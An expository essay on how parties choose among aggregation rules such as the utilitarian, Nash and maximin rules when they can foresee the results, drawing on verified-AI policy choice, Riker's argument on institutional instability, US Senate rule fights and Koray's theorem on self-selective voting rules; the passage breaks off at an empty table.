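# Choosing an aggregation rule when the parties can foresee its results

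## Three rules, three policies and three parties

An aggregation rule is a procedure for choosing one option from a set based on the preferences of several parties. Examples include majority voting and a formula that an arbitrator applies to divide an estate. Social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that deals with group decisions, has produced many such rules but no agreement on which is best. Choosing a rule is also difficult because the parties can often work out beforehand what each rule would give them, and they may then support a rule for that reason.

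Three parties, A, B and C, are enough to show the difficulty. They share an AI system and must choose one policy, or full plan of action, for it. The table gives each party's utility from each of three policies, where a higher number means the party values the policy more.

| Policy | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | **15** | 40 | 1 |
| P2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | **90** | 3 |
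| P3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the largest sum of utilities, which is P1. The Nash rule chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. That point is zero for everyone here, so the gains equal the utilities and the rule chooses P2. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst-off party does best, which is P3. A does best under the utilitarian rule, B under the Nash rule and C under the maximin rule. The difference between a party's best and worst rules is six points for A, three for C and one for B.

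All three policies lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other available option makes one party better off without making another worse off. Moving from P1 to either alternative makes A worse off, moving from P2 makes B worse off, and moving from P3 makes C worse off. A fourth policy worth (5, 4, 2) would be off the frontier, since P2 gives every party more, and none of the three rules would choose it. Some common measures of fairness can favor an option that is worse for everyone. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give the example of two agents who face costs of either (1, 2) or (3, 3). The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, ranks (3, 3) higher because the costs are equal, although both agents have higher costs. The Pareto test rules out options like (3, 3), but it cannot be used to choose among P1, P2 and P3.

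The parties here choose a policy without using lotteries. Allowing lotteries would add options, but if everyone judged a lottery by its expected utility, each rule would still select the same policy.

### Comparing one party's utility with another's

Utilities have no natural unit, and the choices of some rules depend on the scale used for each party. Suppose A's satisfaction were measured on a scale half as long, so that A's column reads 5, 3 and 2. A's wishes have not changed. The sums are now 10, 11 and 10, the products 20, 45 and 32, and the smallest entries 1, 3 and 2, so all three rules select P2. The Nash rule's choice is the same as before, because halving A's column halves every product and leaves their order unchanged. The utilitarian and maximin choices both changed, so anyone who applies those rules has to defend the scale used to compare A's points with C's.

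Hall and colleagues set out which comparisons each rule requires. The utilitarian rule requires comparing gains and losses, for instance judging that A gains more from a move to P1 than B and C lose, but it does not require knowing who is better off overall. Maximin requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. If we take the square root of every entry in the table, maximin still selects P3, but the sums become roughly 6.2, 6.4 and 6.0, so the utilitarian choice shifts to P2.

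The Nash rule requires neither comparison, which limits the conditions it can satisfy. When there are three or more options and no comparison between people at all, the only rankings that satisfy three modest conditions are dictatorial, meaning that one party's utility alone determines the ranking. The ranking must respect unanimous preference, it must not jump when utilities change slightly, and its order of two options must not depend on how people value some other option. Hall and colleagues explain that the Nash rule avoids this result by relaxing the last condition, since it lets one fixed benchmark, the disagreement point, affect the ranking.

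The Nash rule's choice depends heavily on that benchmark, so a party with a better outside option can change the choice in its favour even if the policies stay the same. If A could secure 5 without the others, A would refuse P3, which gives it only 4. A's gains from P1 and P2 would be 5 and 1, the products of the parties' gains would be 20 and 15, and the rule would select P1. If instead C could secure 2 alone, C would refuse P1, the products for P2 and P3 would be 30 and 32, and the rule would select P3.

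Each of the three rules has serious defenders. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism, but *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, points out that they took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi argued for the summing with a theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarizes it this way: if every individual and the social planner have expected-utility preferences, meaning that they rank gambles by probability-weighted average utility, then the Pareto principle leads to a utilitarian evaluation. The premises look weak for so strong a conclusion, but they do not fix the weights in the sum, so anyone who sets A's weight equal to C's has already made the comparison between people that the theorem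 might seem to avoid.

Maximin is prominent because of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls applied this principle to income, wealth and powers across a whole society, not to utility scores in a table, so the economists' maximin rule is only a loose version of it. The main argument for the Nash rule is that applying it requires little knowledge of the parties.

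Hall and colleagues describe the same choice on an electricity grid, where three households generate more power than a line can carry and the operator must cut them back. The utilitarian rule minimises the total energy lost, and some laws require grids to take as much renewable power as they can. The maximin rule minimises the largest single cut, treating the line as a public good. The Nash rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of what each household may feed in, with complete disconnection as the disagreement point, and never shuts anyone off entirely. The households' losses differ under the three rules, although the grid limits are the same.

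### Policies that pass the same proof

The three policies in the table belong to an AI system, which raises the question of whether making the system safe would settle which one to run. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most demanding account of what "safe" could mean. Its approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof, and a policy that has one is a verified policy. Weaker certificates put an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

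The proof holds only relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate how much this matters. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy with a proof covering those steps should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90%. The method is also far from general use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found no approach that is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and harmless to the agent's usefulness. It also found that translations from plain language into formal specifications tend to be correct in form but often get the meaning wrong. A valid proof can therefore give false assurance if it relies on a mistranslated specification.

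Even if all of that goes well, the proof does not rank the policies that pass it. Dalrymple and colleagues separate a safety specification from an open-ended reward because a system should be able to satisfy a specification completely, after which nothing pushes it to keep optimising.

One of their examples is a data centre that runs applications for several tenants. The specification covers allocation according to the business agreements, legal limits such as caps on computing power, and protection against breaches. Let A, B and C be the tenants, and let P1, P2 and P3 be three ways of scheduling their work. If each schedule honours the contracts, stays under the cap and prevents breaches, each gets its certificate, but the certificate for P1 does not reflect A's tenfold advantage over C. The contracts might fix every tenant's share exactly, leaving nothing to choose. If they don't, someone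 has to choose among schedules that all meet the specification but give the tenants different shares.

The parties could write fairness into the specification, but this would shift their dispute to the choice of minimum. A clause giving every tenant at least 3 points excludes P1. A clause giving every tenant at least 4 also excludes P2, leaving the maximin choice as the only policy that passes. A and C would then argue about whether the minimum should be 3 or 4, knowing which policies each number would exclude.

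An ordinary safety clause is not always neutral between the parties either. If P1 failed its proof for reasons unrelated to fairness, A would lose its best policy, and the utilitarian and Nash rules would both select P2. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report who defines such constraints and whether they disproportionately suppress some populations. It also treats equal weighting, max-min welfare and the other aggregation rules as expressions of different normative priorities, which predictive accuracy cannot decide between.

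People who work on verification have noticed this gap. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding thesis of a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, named as a substantial risk that a recipe for making systems obey arbitrary specifications might serve specifications that some affected stakeholders had no part in shaping. Later that year the agency's call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), invited work on "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled, and on ways to explore the Pareto frontier of policies. The programme was therefore seeking an aggregation rule to go with the verifier it already planned. According to its current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis of May 2026 now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity, and the agency has cancelled a planned second round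 of applications to physical systems such as power grids, where several parties would most plainly have shared one verified policy.

The need for a rule does not depend on proofs, however. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that aligning any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person is a problem of social choice, and that the standard training method, which uses human ratings of a model's answers, largely avoids this problem. Verification makes the problem easier to see, because once safety is no longer a reason to prefer one policy to another, the parties must choose on the basis of who gets what.

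### The veil of ignorance

Philosophers have long imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they are, so that nobody can choose principles to suit themselves. Harsanyi's *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953) sketches a version in which a person judges a society as if he had an equal chance of landing in any position in it. Rawls made the idea famous as the veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his parties as knowing general facts about psychology, economics and politics, but nothing of their own characteristics, social circumstances or conception of a good life. From behind the veil they choose principles of justice for the society they will live in.

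Behind Harsanyi's veil, the chooser has an equal chance of being A, B or C. In the table, P1 is then worth 5 on average, P2 about 4.7 and P3 4, so the chooser takes P1. Rawls's parties have no basis for assigning such odds, and Rawls argued that they would guard against the worst position, which in the table means choosing P3. The veil removes the motive to favour oneself, but impartial choosers can still disagree about how to treat risk and the badly off.

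John Locke's social contract illustrates why Rawls hid so much from the parties. Locke's parties know everything about themselves, including their sex, property and talents. He supposed that most of them, including all the women and every man who didn't meet a strict property qualification, would rationally give up an equal political voice to gain the benefits of organised society. According to the Encyclopedia, he therefore considered it legitimate for a constitution to give the vote only to a small class of propertied men. Every party to that bargain could be better off than with no bargain, which is also true of C under P1.

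Behind either Harsanyi's veil or Rawls's, the chooser can study the whole table but does not know which column is theirs. Tenants, companies or governments in an actual negotiation do know. A knows that "the largest sum" means 10 for A. When C argues for the worst-off party, the others can see that C is the worst-off party under P1 and P2. Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments may be as good as ever, but each party now hears them from another party that knows what it would get if the conclusion were accepted.

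## How preferences over outcomes become preferences over rules

When A, B and C choose among the three rules, each can work out which policy every rule would select and what that policy is worth to it. A party that ranks the rules only by this calculation has an outcome-induced preference. Write X for the set of available policies, u for the list of everyone's utilities, and f(u, X) for the policy that rule f selects. Party i then prefers rule f to rule g, for those utilities and policies, when

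uᵢ(f(u, X)) > uᵢ(g(u, X)),

and i is indifferent when the two sides are equal. The ranking holds only for that u and that X. If a policy drops out or somebody's tastes change, the party has to work it out again.

In the first table, A gets 10 from the utilitarian rule, 6 from the Nash rule and 4 from maximin, and ranks them in that order. C gets 1, 3 and 4, so it ranks them in the reverse order. B gets 5 from the Nash rule and 4 from each of the others, so it puts Nash first and is indifferent between the other two.

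A party that is unsure of u or X compares expected utilities instead, using its own beliefs. Suppose P1 has an even chance of failing its safety proof. If it fails, the utilitarian rule selects P2, and the other two rules' selections don't change. B now expects 4.5 from the utilitarian rule, 5 from the Nash rule and 4 from maximin, so it is no longer indifferent. In the same order, A expects 8, 6 and 4 and C expects 2, 3 and 4, and neither changes its ranking.

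If the parties vote on the rules in pairs, with P1 available, the Nash rule wins. B and C prefer it to the utilitarian rule, and A and B prefer it to maximin. If they vote on the policies in pairs, P2 wins by the same votes, because a party with outcome-induced preferences prefers one rule to another exactly when it prefers the first rule's policy to the second's. A plurality vote would end in a tie, with one vote for each rule. The parties therefore need a rule for choosing the rule, and the economist Semih Koray proved a theorem about this regress.

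Under this definition, anyone with outcome-induced preferences is indifferent between two rules that select the same policy, however differently the rules work. For example, the rule "run whichever policy B likes best" and the Nash rule both select P2, so A and C are indifferent between making B a dictator and adopting the Nash rule.

### Riker's argument

William Riker gave the general version of the argument in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980). He was responding to a generation of research that had looked for an equilibrium of tastes, roughly an option that no majority would vote to replace, and had found that one rarely exists. He recommended that his fellow political scientists go back to studying institutions, but he described institutions as "congealed tastes", which makes it doubtful that they avoid the instability of tastes.

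His argument starts from the premise that institutions affect outcomes. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) illustrates this with five friends in a car deciding where to eat. Two want seafood, one wants ribs, one wants Tex-Mex, and the driver is vegan. Under plurality voting, they go to the seafood restaurant. If the driver decides, they presumably go somewhere else, although nobody's tastes have changed.

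The argument also needs people to know this about institutions and to act on it. Students of the United States Congress seem to take it for granted. Aldrich and Shepsle (2014), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, observe that scholars and journalists suppose that legislative arrangements "stack the deck" for some outcomes and against others. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, writes that people can't rationally select an institution until they have worked out the equilibrium that each alternative would lead to.

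The remaining premise is that people choose their institutions through social decisions like any other. Riker concludes that "the rules are also not in equilibrium" in a passage of the 1980 article quoted in Pipes and Theories' *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011). People who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change them, and will often succeed. Riker treats institutions as more alternatives to choose among, except that their instability probably takes longer to show.

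The instability itself comes from majority cycles. Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, works through the textbook case, in which three groups of equal size rank three options so that a majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. Whichever option wins, most voters would rather have a different one. Rules can form such a cycle too. Suppose the parties faced these policies instead of the original three:

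| Policy | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 12 | 2 | 3 | **17** | 72 | 2 |
| Q2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 | **84** | 2 |
| Q3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule selects Q1, the Nash rule Q2 and maximin Q3. A and C prefer the utilitarian rule to the Nash rule, A and B prefer the Nash rule to maximin, and B and C prefer maximin to the utilitarian rule, so each rule loses to one of the others.

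Whoever decides the order of voting can now decide the result. If the parties first choose between the utilitarian and Nash rules, the utilitarian rule wins but then loses to maximin, C's favourite. If they start with Nash against maximin, Nash wins but then loses to the utilitarian rule, A's favourite. If they start with maximin against the utilitarian rule, maximin wins but then loses to Nash, B's favourite.

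Voters can also manipulate the result. Under the order that favours C, A can vote for the Nash rule in the first round, although it prefers the utilitarian rule. The Nash rule then wins both rounds and A gets 7 instead of 4. Nurmi describes the same strategy for votes on ordinary options. According to Damiani's *Looking for a Science of Politics* (2026), Riker coined the word "heresthetics" for this kind of manipulation.

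How far manipulation can go depends on the options. Nurmi explains results by the political scientist Richard McKelvey for cases where options vary continuously along several dimensions and every option loses to some other. In these cases, an agenda-setter who knows everyone's utilities can lead sincere voters to any option, even one off the Pareto frontier. Nurmi also gives a small example in which a sequence of majority votes ends at an option that every voter likes less than one they discarded earlier. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, the instability affects not only majority rule but every "non-collegial" decision rule, which roughly means one where nobody holds a veto.

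The two tables show that only part of Riker's conclusion follows from his premises. In the first table, P2 beats both alternatives, so the vote on rules is as stable as the vote on policies. When preferences are outcome-induced, a conflict over outcomes always becomes a conflict over rules, but the vote on rules is unstable only if majority choice among the outcomes is already unstable. Riker thought this instability was nearly always present in politics, but parties choosing from a short list of policies would have to check for it.

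Stability would not end the dispute either. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) point out in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that the losers under an equilibrium still have reason to upset it. They can introduce new options, change how people judge the old ones, take the decision to another forum, leave, or campaign for a different rule. In the first table, A would still gain 4 points if the utilitarian rule replaced the Nash rule, so it has reason to keep seeking that change.

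### Replies to Riker

Peter Ordeshook and Douglas Rae commented on Riker's article in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*, and Riker (1980) answered both in *A Reply to Ordeshook and Rae*. Riker had contrasted politics with markets, which he thought economists could predict because markets settle into equilibrium. In Damiani's detailed account, Ordeshook objected that the stability of markets is also a fiction, a property of the economists' models.

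Ordeshook gave the example of one seller facing two buyers. If the buyers compete, the seller takes the whole gain from trade. If they form a cartel and bargain together, the outcome could lie anywhere along the Pareto frontier. An equilibrium exists in both cases, but an observer can't predict the outcome from that fact alone. This is a good argument against Riker's pessimism about political science as a predictive discipline. If anything, though, the example supports the claim that people treat rules as stand-ins for outcomes, since the buyers would plainly prefer a rule that permits cartels.

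In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, a study of how the American founders designed the presidency, Riker (1984) argued that people with the same goals in the same circumstances will choose alike, which allows scholars to find regularities in politics.

Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered the chaos results differently. Real legislatures do not put every option to a vote against every other. Committees can block bills within their jurisdictions, and a Speaker can control what reaches the floor. These powers may hold an outcome in place even when a majority would prefer something else. Shepsle called such an outcome a structure-induced equilibrium.

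In the second table, suppose maximin is in force and C controls which proposals for a new rule come to a vote. Only the Nash rule could defeat maximin, so C never puts it forward, and maximin survives. But A and B both prefer the Nash rule, so they now have a common reason to take the agenda away from C. This illustrates Riker's reply that institutions do not come from outside the process, so a theory can't simply assume them. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* describes this as the most important criticism of the structure-induced approach.

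Shepsle later came much closer to agreeing with that criticism. *The Rules of the Game* contrasts two views of what an institution is. In the first, which he associates with the economist Douglass North, institutions are constraints that the theorist takes as given when asking how people play within them. Shepsle admits that his own early work did this, and that it did not explain where rules come from, why they last or why anyone obeys them. In the second, which he associates with Andrew Schotter, Randall Calvert and Avner Greif, the rules are an equilibrium. They last as long as nearly everyone finds it worthwhile to follow them, given that nearly everyone else does. This view accepts Riker's premise that people choose their rules but not his expectation that rules will be unstable, since everyone who could overturn a rule may well find it worth keeping.

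If people choose a rule for its results, it is unclear whether the rule can have any effect of its own. *Endogenous Selection of Institutions and Their Exogenous Effects* raises this question for comparative politics, where researchers often use institutions to explain policies. In the first table the rule has no such effect, because a majority vote on policies gives P2, and a majority vote on rules gives the Nash rule, which also gives P2. The rule would matter if it stayed in force after the parties' circumstances had changed. Whether it does depends on how hard it is to replace.

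### How hard it is to change a rule

The United States Senate has made its rules harder to change than its laws. Under the rules Shepsle describes, ending debate on an ordinary bill takes three-fifths of the members in office, but ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of those present and voting. Another rule carries the rules over from one Congress to the next. From 1949 onward, senators proposed a revision, usually of the filibuster rule, at the start of almost every Congress. The proposals kept failing because too few members would vote to end debate.

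In 1975 Senator James Pearson moved that the Senate immediately close debate on a revision of its rules, under its constitutional power to set its own procedures. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, objected that the existing rules forbade this. A majority set aside his objection, and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who was presiding, took that vote as permission to proceed. Senator James Allen complained that the Senate was following the terms of a motion it had not yet adopted. The eventual compromise lowered the threshold for closing debate on ordinary business but kept it at two-thirds for changes to the rules.

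In 1890, the Democratic minority in the U.S. House was blocking business by refusing to answer when the clerk called their names, so that the House would lack a quorum. On one vote, over a contested election, 161 members voted yes, 2 voted no and 165 sat silent. Speaker Thomas Reed had the doors locked, told the clerk to count the silent members as present, and announced that the vote had carried. The House wrote the practice into its rules two weeks later.

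On balance, these cases support Riker. Supermajority requirements delayed change in the Senate for decades, but they lasted only as long as a majority was willing to respect them. Shepsle concludes that institutions constrain people until a decisive coalition decides otherwise.

Making rules hard to change also favours whatever rule is already in force, an effect that Riker's argument leaves out. Suppose A, B and C can replace their rule only by unanimous consent. Every replacement would make at least one of them worse off, so the current rule stays, which is what A wants if it is the utilitarian rule.

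Fiorina and Shepsle describe a milder version, in which four voters choose among five options and it takes three votes to replace one option with another. Four of the options form a cycle in which each defeats the next. The voters split two against two between the fifth option and each of the others, so the group will keep the fifth option if it starts there but will never reach it from any other. A rule with that kind of support could last indefinitely even though the group could not have voted it in.

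### Rules that cover many decisions

A legislature that changes its filibuster rule changes it for every later bill, including bills nobody has thought of yet. Shepsle suggests that this is why so many attempts to change the Senate's rule failed between 1917 and 1975. Many senators probably expected that a high threshold would sometimes help them on matters they cared about a great deal. He also draws on work by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, who found that uncertainty about who would gain from a change can keep a rule in place even when everyone knows that most people would gain.

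Senators who are unsure what a rule will produce may still have outcome-induced preferences over rules, but they can estimate the expected utilities only roughly. Some constitutional economists argue that such uncertainty makes it easier to agree on durable, general rules than on single decisions. In the Senate, it seems mostly to have led members to agree to keep the existing rules.

People may also be tempted to break a general rule in a single case. In 1977 two senators held up a natural gas bill for thirteen days by submitting hundreds of amendments before debate closed. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, would have needed two-thirds of the senators to end debate on a change to the rules, and could then have faced the same tactic again. Instead he got Vice President Walter Mondale to rule that the chair could strike out defective amendments without waiting for a senator to object, and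 the two disposed of the amendments faster than anyone could appeal. Byrd did not change the rule itself until 1979. Shepsle reasons that a majority may prefer an occasional breach to a revision, because a revision affects every bill rather than just one.

Generality therefore weakens the link between preferences over outcomes and preferences over a rule's wording, but it protects the rule less well when a majority badly wants a particular result. It gives A, B and C no protection if they are choosing a rule for one decision from one table.

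### Valuing a procedure for itself

In the 1975 debate, Mansfield said that his objection was separate from his own views on the filibuster. He may or may not have been sincere, but people do sometimes defend a procedure that works against them, and the definition of outcome-induced preference has no room for that. One way to allow for it is to add a term vᵢ(f), the value that party i places on using rule f whatever the rule selects. Party i then prefers f to g when

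uᵢ(f(u, X)) + vᵢ(f) > uᵢ(g(u, X)) + vᵢ(g).

The first table shows how large this term would have to be to change each party's choice. A would give up P1 for P2 only if it valued the Nash procedure more than 4 points above the utilitarian one. C would need a little over 1 point to move from maximin to the Nash rule, and B would need a little over 1 point to move away from it.

Suppose B is a utilitarian who values the utilitarian procedure at 2 points, and nobody else cares about procedure. B now values the utilitarian rule at 6 and the Nash rule at 5. A and B vote for the utilitarian rule against either rival, and the parties run P1. Had they voted directly on the policies, B would have voted with C for P2 over P1, and P2 would have won. A modest attachment to a procedure, held by the party with the least at stake, can make a vote on rules lead to a different policy than a vote on outcomes.

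The attachment also accounts for the case of B as dictator. A party that objects to the dictatorship but accepts the Nash rule, when both would select P2, places some value on the procedure. Surveys and laboratory experiments can help measure how much. Riker's argument requires only that this value be small compared with what the parties stand to gain or lose.

### Arguing about the utility scale

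Even if the parties agreed on a rule, they could continue the same dispute over the numbers they put into it, because the utilitarian and maximin choices depend on the scale used for each party. Multiplying C's utilities by ten changes C's column to 10, 30 and 40. The sums become 24, 41 and 48, so the utilitarian rule selects P3. The smallest entries become 4, 5 and 4, so maximin selects P2. The Nash rule still selects P2, as it would after any such change of scale.

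After the change of units, C ranks the utilitarian rule first instead of last, because it is the only rule that selects P3. A made the opposite change. C would not have switched if it had been attached to maximin as a principle, so it must have preferred P3 all along.

Under the utilitarian rule, multiplying C's utilities by ten is equivalent to giving C a weight of ten in the sum. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. The table below shows which policy each rule selects as the multiplier on C's utilities rises.

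| Multiplier on C's utilities | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1⅓ | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| Between 1⅓ and 1½ | P1 | P2 | P2 |
| Between 1½ and 3 | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| Above 3 | P3 | P2 | P2 |

If the parties have already agreed on the utilitarian rule, A wants a multiplier below 1½, B wants one between 1½ and 3, and C wants one above 3. Their disagreement over P1, P2 and P3 has become a disagreement about units. If they have agreed on maximin instead, C does best when its numbers are small, because maximin protects whoever has the smallest number, and A and B do best when C's numbers are large. C might therefore claim that its needs are ten times as urgent as the table suggests if the others have accepted the utilitarian rule, and deny it if they have accepted maximin.

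The Nash rule has the advantage that nobody gains from arguing about the multiplier, although the parties can still argue about the disagreement point. When the multiplier lies between 1½ and 3, all three rules select P2, so the parties would have no reason to dispute the choice of rule, and A and C would put all their effort into disputing the scale.

One candidate for a neutral scale sets each party's disagreement point at 0 and its favourite policy at 1. For P1, P2 and P3, A's values are then 1, 0.6 and 0.4, B's are 0.8, 1 and 0.8, and C's are 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The method treats everyone alike and needs no judgment about whose satisfaction is greater. The sums are 2.05, 2.35 and 2.2, the smallest values are 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4, and the products are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.32, so every rule selects P2. B would gladly recommend the method because P2 is its favourite policy, but A and C can also work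 out the result before they agree to it.

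## Rules that choose themselves

A, B and C might try to end the regress by applying a rule to the choice of rule. Before adopting the Nash rule, they could use it to choose among the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. A rule that selects itself is called self-selective. If the Nash rule selected maximin instead, following it would mean giving it up. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) defines self-selectivity precisely for voting rules and proves that almost none of them have it.

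### What the test requires

Koray's voting rules take the voters' rankings of the options, without ties, and return one option without using utilities. To test a rule F, Koray puts it on a list with rival rules. Voters prefer one rule to another when they prefer the option it selects, so they are indifferent between rules that select the same option. These ties must be broken before F can choose from the list, because F only accepts rankings without ties. F passes if it selects itself under at least one way of breaking the ties. It is universally self-selective if it passes for every set of rankings, any number of options, and every finite list of neutral rivals.

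Koray and Slinko (2008), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, explain why a rule need only select itself under one way of breaking the ties. Suppose all voters rank the same option first and every rule on the list selects it. The voters are then indifferent among the rules, so breaking the ties can produce any rankings of them. A rule could select itself under all these rankings only by ignoring them.

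Koray proved that, when there can be three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial.

A rule is neutral if it ignores the names of the options, so swapping two names on every ballot also swaps them in the result. The test relies on neutrality because F has to choose among rules as well as policies, and its choice among rules shouldn't depend on which comes first on the ballot.

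A rule is unanimous if it selects any option that every voter ranks first. This condition excludes the anti-dictatorial rules, each of which always selects the option that one particular voter likes least. When an anti-dictatorial rule is applied to a list of rules that includes it, it selects itself, because no rule can be worse for that voter than one that always selects the voter's last choice.

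A dictatorial rule always selects one particular voter's favourite. It passes for a similar reason, since no rival can give the dictator a better result. The hard part of the theorem is proving that every other neutral and unanimous rule fails for some rankings and some list of rivals.

### A rule that selects its rival

Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, give an example with five voters and four options.

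| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | x | y | z | w |
| 4 and 5 | y | z | w | x |

The plurality rule selects the option with the most first places, which is x. The Borda rule gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each fourth. The totals are 14 for x, 17 for y, 12 for z and 7 for w, so the Borda rule selects y.

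Now the voters use the Borda rule to choose between the two rules. Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer x to y, so they rank plurality first, while voters 4 and 5 rank Borda first. With two points for a first place and one for a second, plurality gets 8 points and Borda gets 7, so the Borda rule selects plurality.

Plurality can fail in the same way. In a second example, two voters rank x first, and the other three rank it last and each have a different favourite. Plurality selects x, which has two first places to one for each of the others. Borda selects y, which is first on one ballot and second on the other four. Three of the five voters prefer y to x, so both rules select Borda over plurality.

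Several rules can also select themselves under the same rankings. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters and four options where the Borda rule, plurality, plurality with a runoff, and any rule that selects the majority winner each give a different option. Each voter therefore ranks the four rules in the same order as the options they give. A neutral rule must then select the rule that gives its own choice of option, which is itself. In the five-voter example, the two rules on the list give only two of the four options, and the Borda rule's choice changes when z and w are missing.

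### Why only dictatorships pass

In the proof, suppose F selects x from some list of options. Take any shorter list that still contains x, and for each of its other options find a rival rule that selects that option from the full list. Voters rank F and these rivals exactly as they rank the options on the shorter list, so F selects itself only if it would also select x from the shorter list. A universally self-selective rule must therefore keep the same choice whenever losing options drop out. This is a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

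Unanimity and independence imply another of Arrow's conditions, that F never selects an option if every voter prefers some other available option to it. Suppose every voter prefers y to x but F selects x. If all the options except x and y drop out, independence requires F to keep selecting x. But everyone now ranks y first, so unanimity requires F to select y.

F also yields a ranking of the options for the group, in which x ranks above y if F would select x from those two alone. This ranking has no cycles. Suppose x ranks above y and y above z, and consider what F selects from all three. It can't select z, because it would still select z after x dropped out, and y ranks above z. It can't select y, because it would still select y after z dropped out, and x ranks above y. It must therefore select x, and it would still do so after y dropped out, so x ranks above z.

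Arrow proved that with three or more options, any method that meets these conditions for all possible rankings is a dictatorship. Koray and Slinko adapt his argument, which narrows down the people who control the outcome. Call a set of voters decisive if the group ranking follows them on any pair of options where they all agree and everyone else disagrees with them. If we divide the voters into two sets, one of the two has to be decisive. Now divide that decisive set into two parts, and suppose the voters have these rankings:

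| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part one | a | b | c |
| Part two | b | c | a |
| Everyone else | c | a | b |

Both parts prefer b to c, so the group ranks b above c. If the group ranks b above a, it sides with part two against everyone else, so part two is decisive on its own. Otherwise the group ranks a above b, and therefore a above c. Only part one prefers a to c, so part one is decisive on its own. Repeating the division leaves a single decisive voter. Under unanimity, a few further steps show that F always selects this voter's favourite.

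Koray also proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective exactly when it satisfies independence and is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. Passing the test therefore requires two of the most demanding properties in voting theory, so failing it doesn't show that a rule has an unusual defect.

### Excluding unreasonable rivals

The most obvious objection to the theorem is that it allows any neutral rule on the list. For each option, even one that everybody dislikes, the proof needs a rival rule that selects it. Koray and Slinko point out that no society would consider some of these rules, so they ask what happens if a society excludes inefficient rules in advance, through something like a constitution.

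Koray and Slinko proved that, with at least three voters, the self-selective rules are exactly the dictatorial and the Pareto anti-dictatorial ones if two conditions hold. Every rule on the list must select only Pareto-optimal options, and the pool of possible rivals must be rich enough that, for any rankings, each Pareto-optimal option is selected by some rule in it. A Pareto anti-dictatorial rule selects the Pareto-optimal option that a particular voter likes least. They also proved a more general theorem for constitutions that admit other sets of options, as long as these sets always include every voter's favourite and meet some further conditions.

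Koray and Slinko defend the new rules because they are efficient, depend on everyone's opinions and give nobody an unfair advantage. However, such a rule clearly disadvantages one voter. If that voter is A, the rule selects P3 from the first table, which gives A 4. A could also do better by lying. If A claimed to like P3 best and P1 least, everyone would seem to prefer P2 to P1, so P1 would no longer appear Pareto-optimal. The rule would then select P2, A's supposed worst choice among the remaining policies, and A would get 6. The escape is mathematically valid, but it is hard to imagine A, B or C agreeing to be the disadvantaged voter.

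Restricting the voters' rankings is more promising. *Explorations of self-selective social choice functions* (1999), a thesis that Koray supervised, shows that some non-dictatorial rules are self-selective when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be put in a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. The first table fits this pattern if the policies are in the order P1, P2, P3, because A's utilities fall along the line, C's rise, and B's are highest in the middle. The thesis also shows that if the rules are limited to those that select some voter's favourite, only dictatorships are self-selective.

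### Families of rules

Perhaps a rule needn't select itself, as long as it selects something its supporters would accept. *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions* (Şenocak, 2009), another thesis supervised by Koray, applies the test to a whole family of rules. A family is selection-closed if each member selects some member of the family, even when the list of options includes rules from outside it.

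| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
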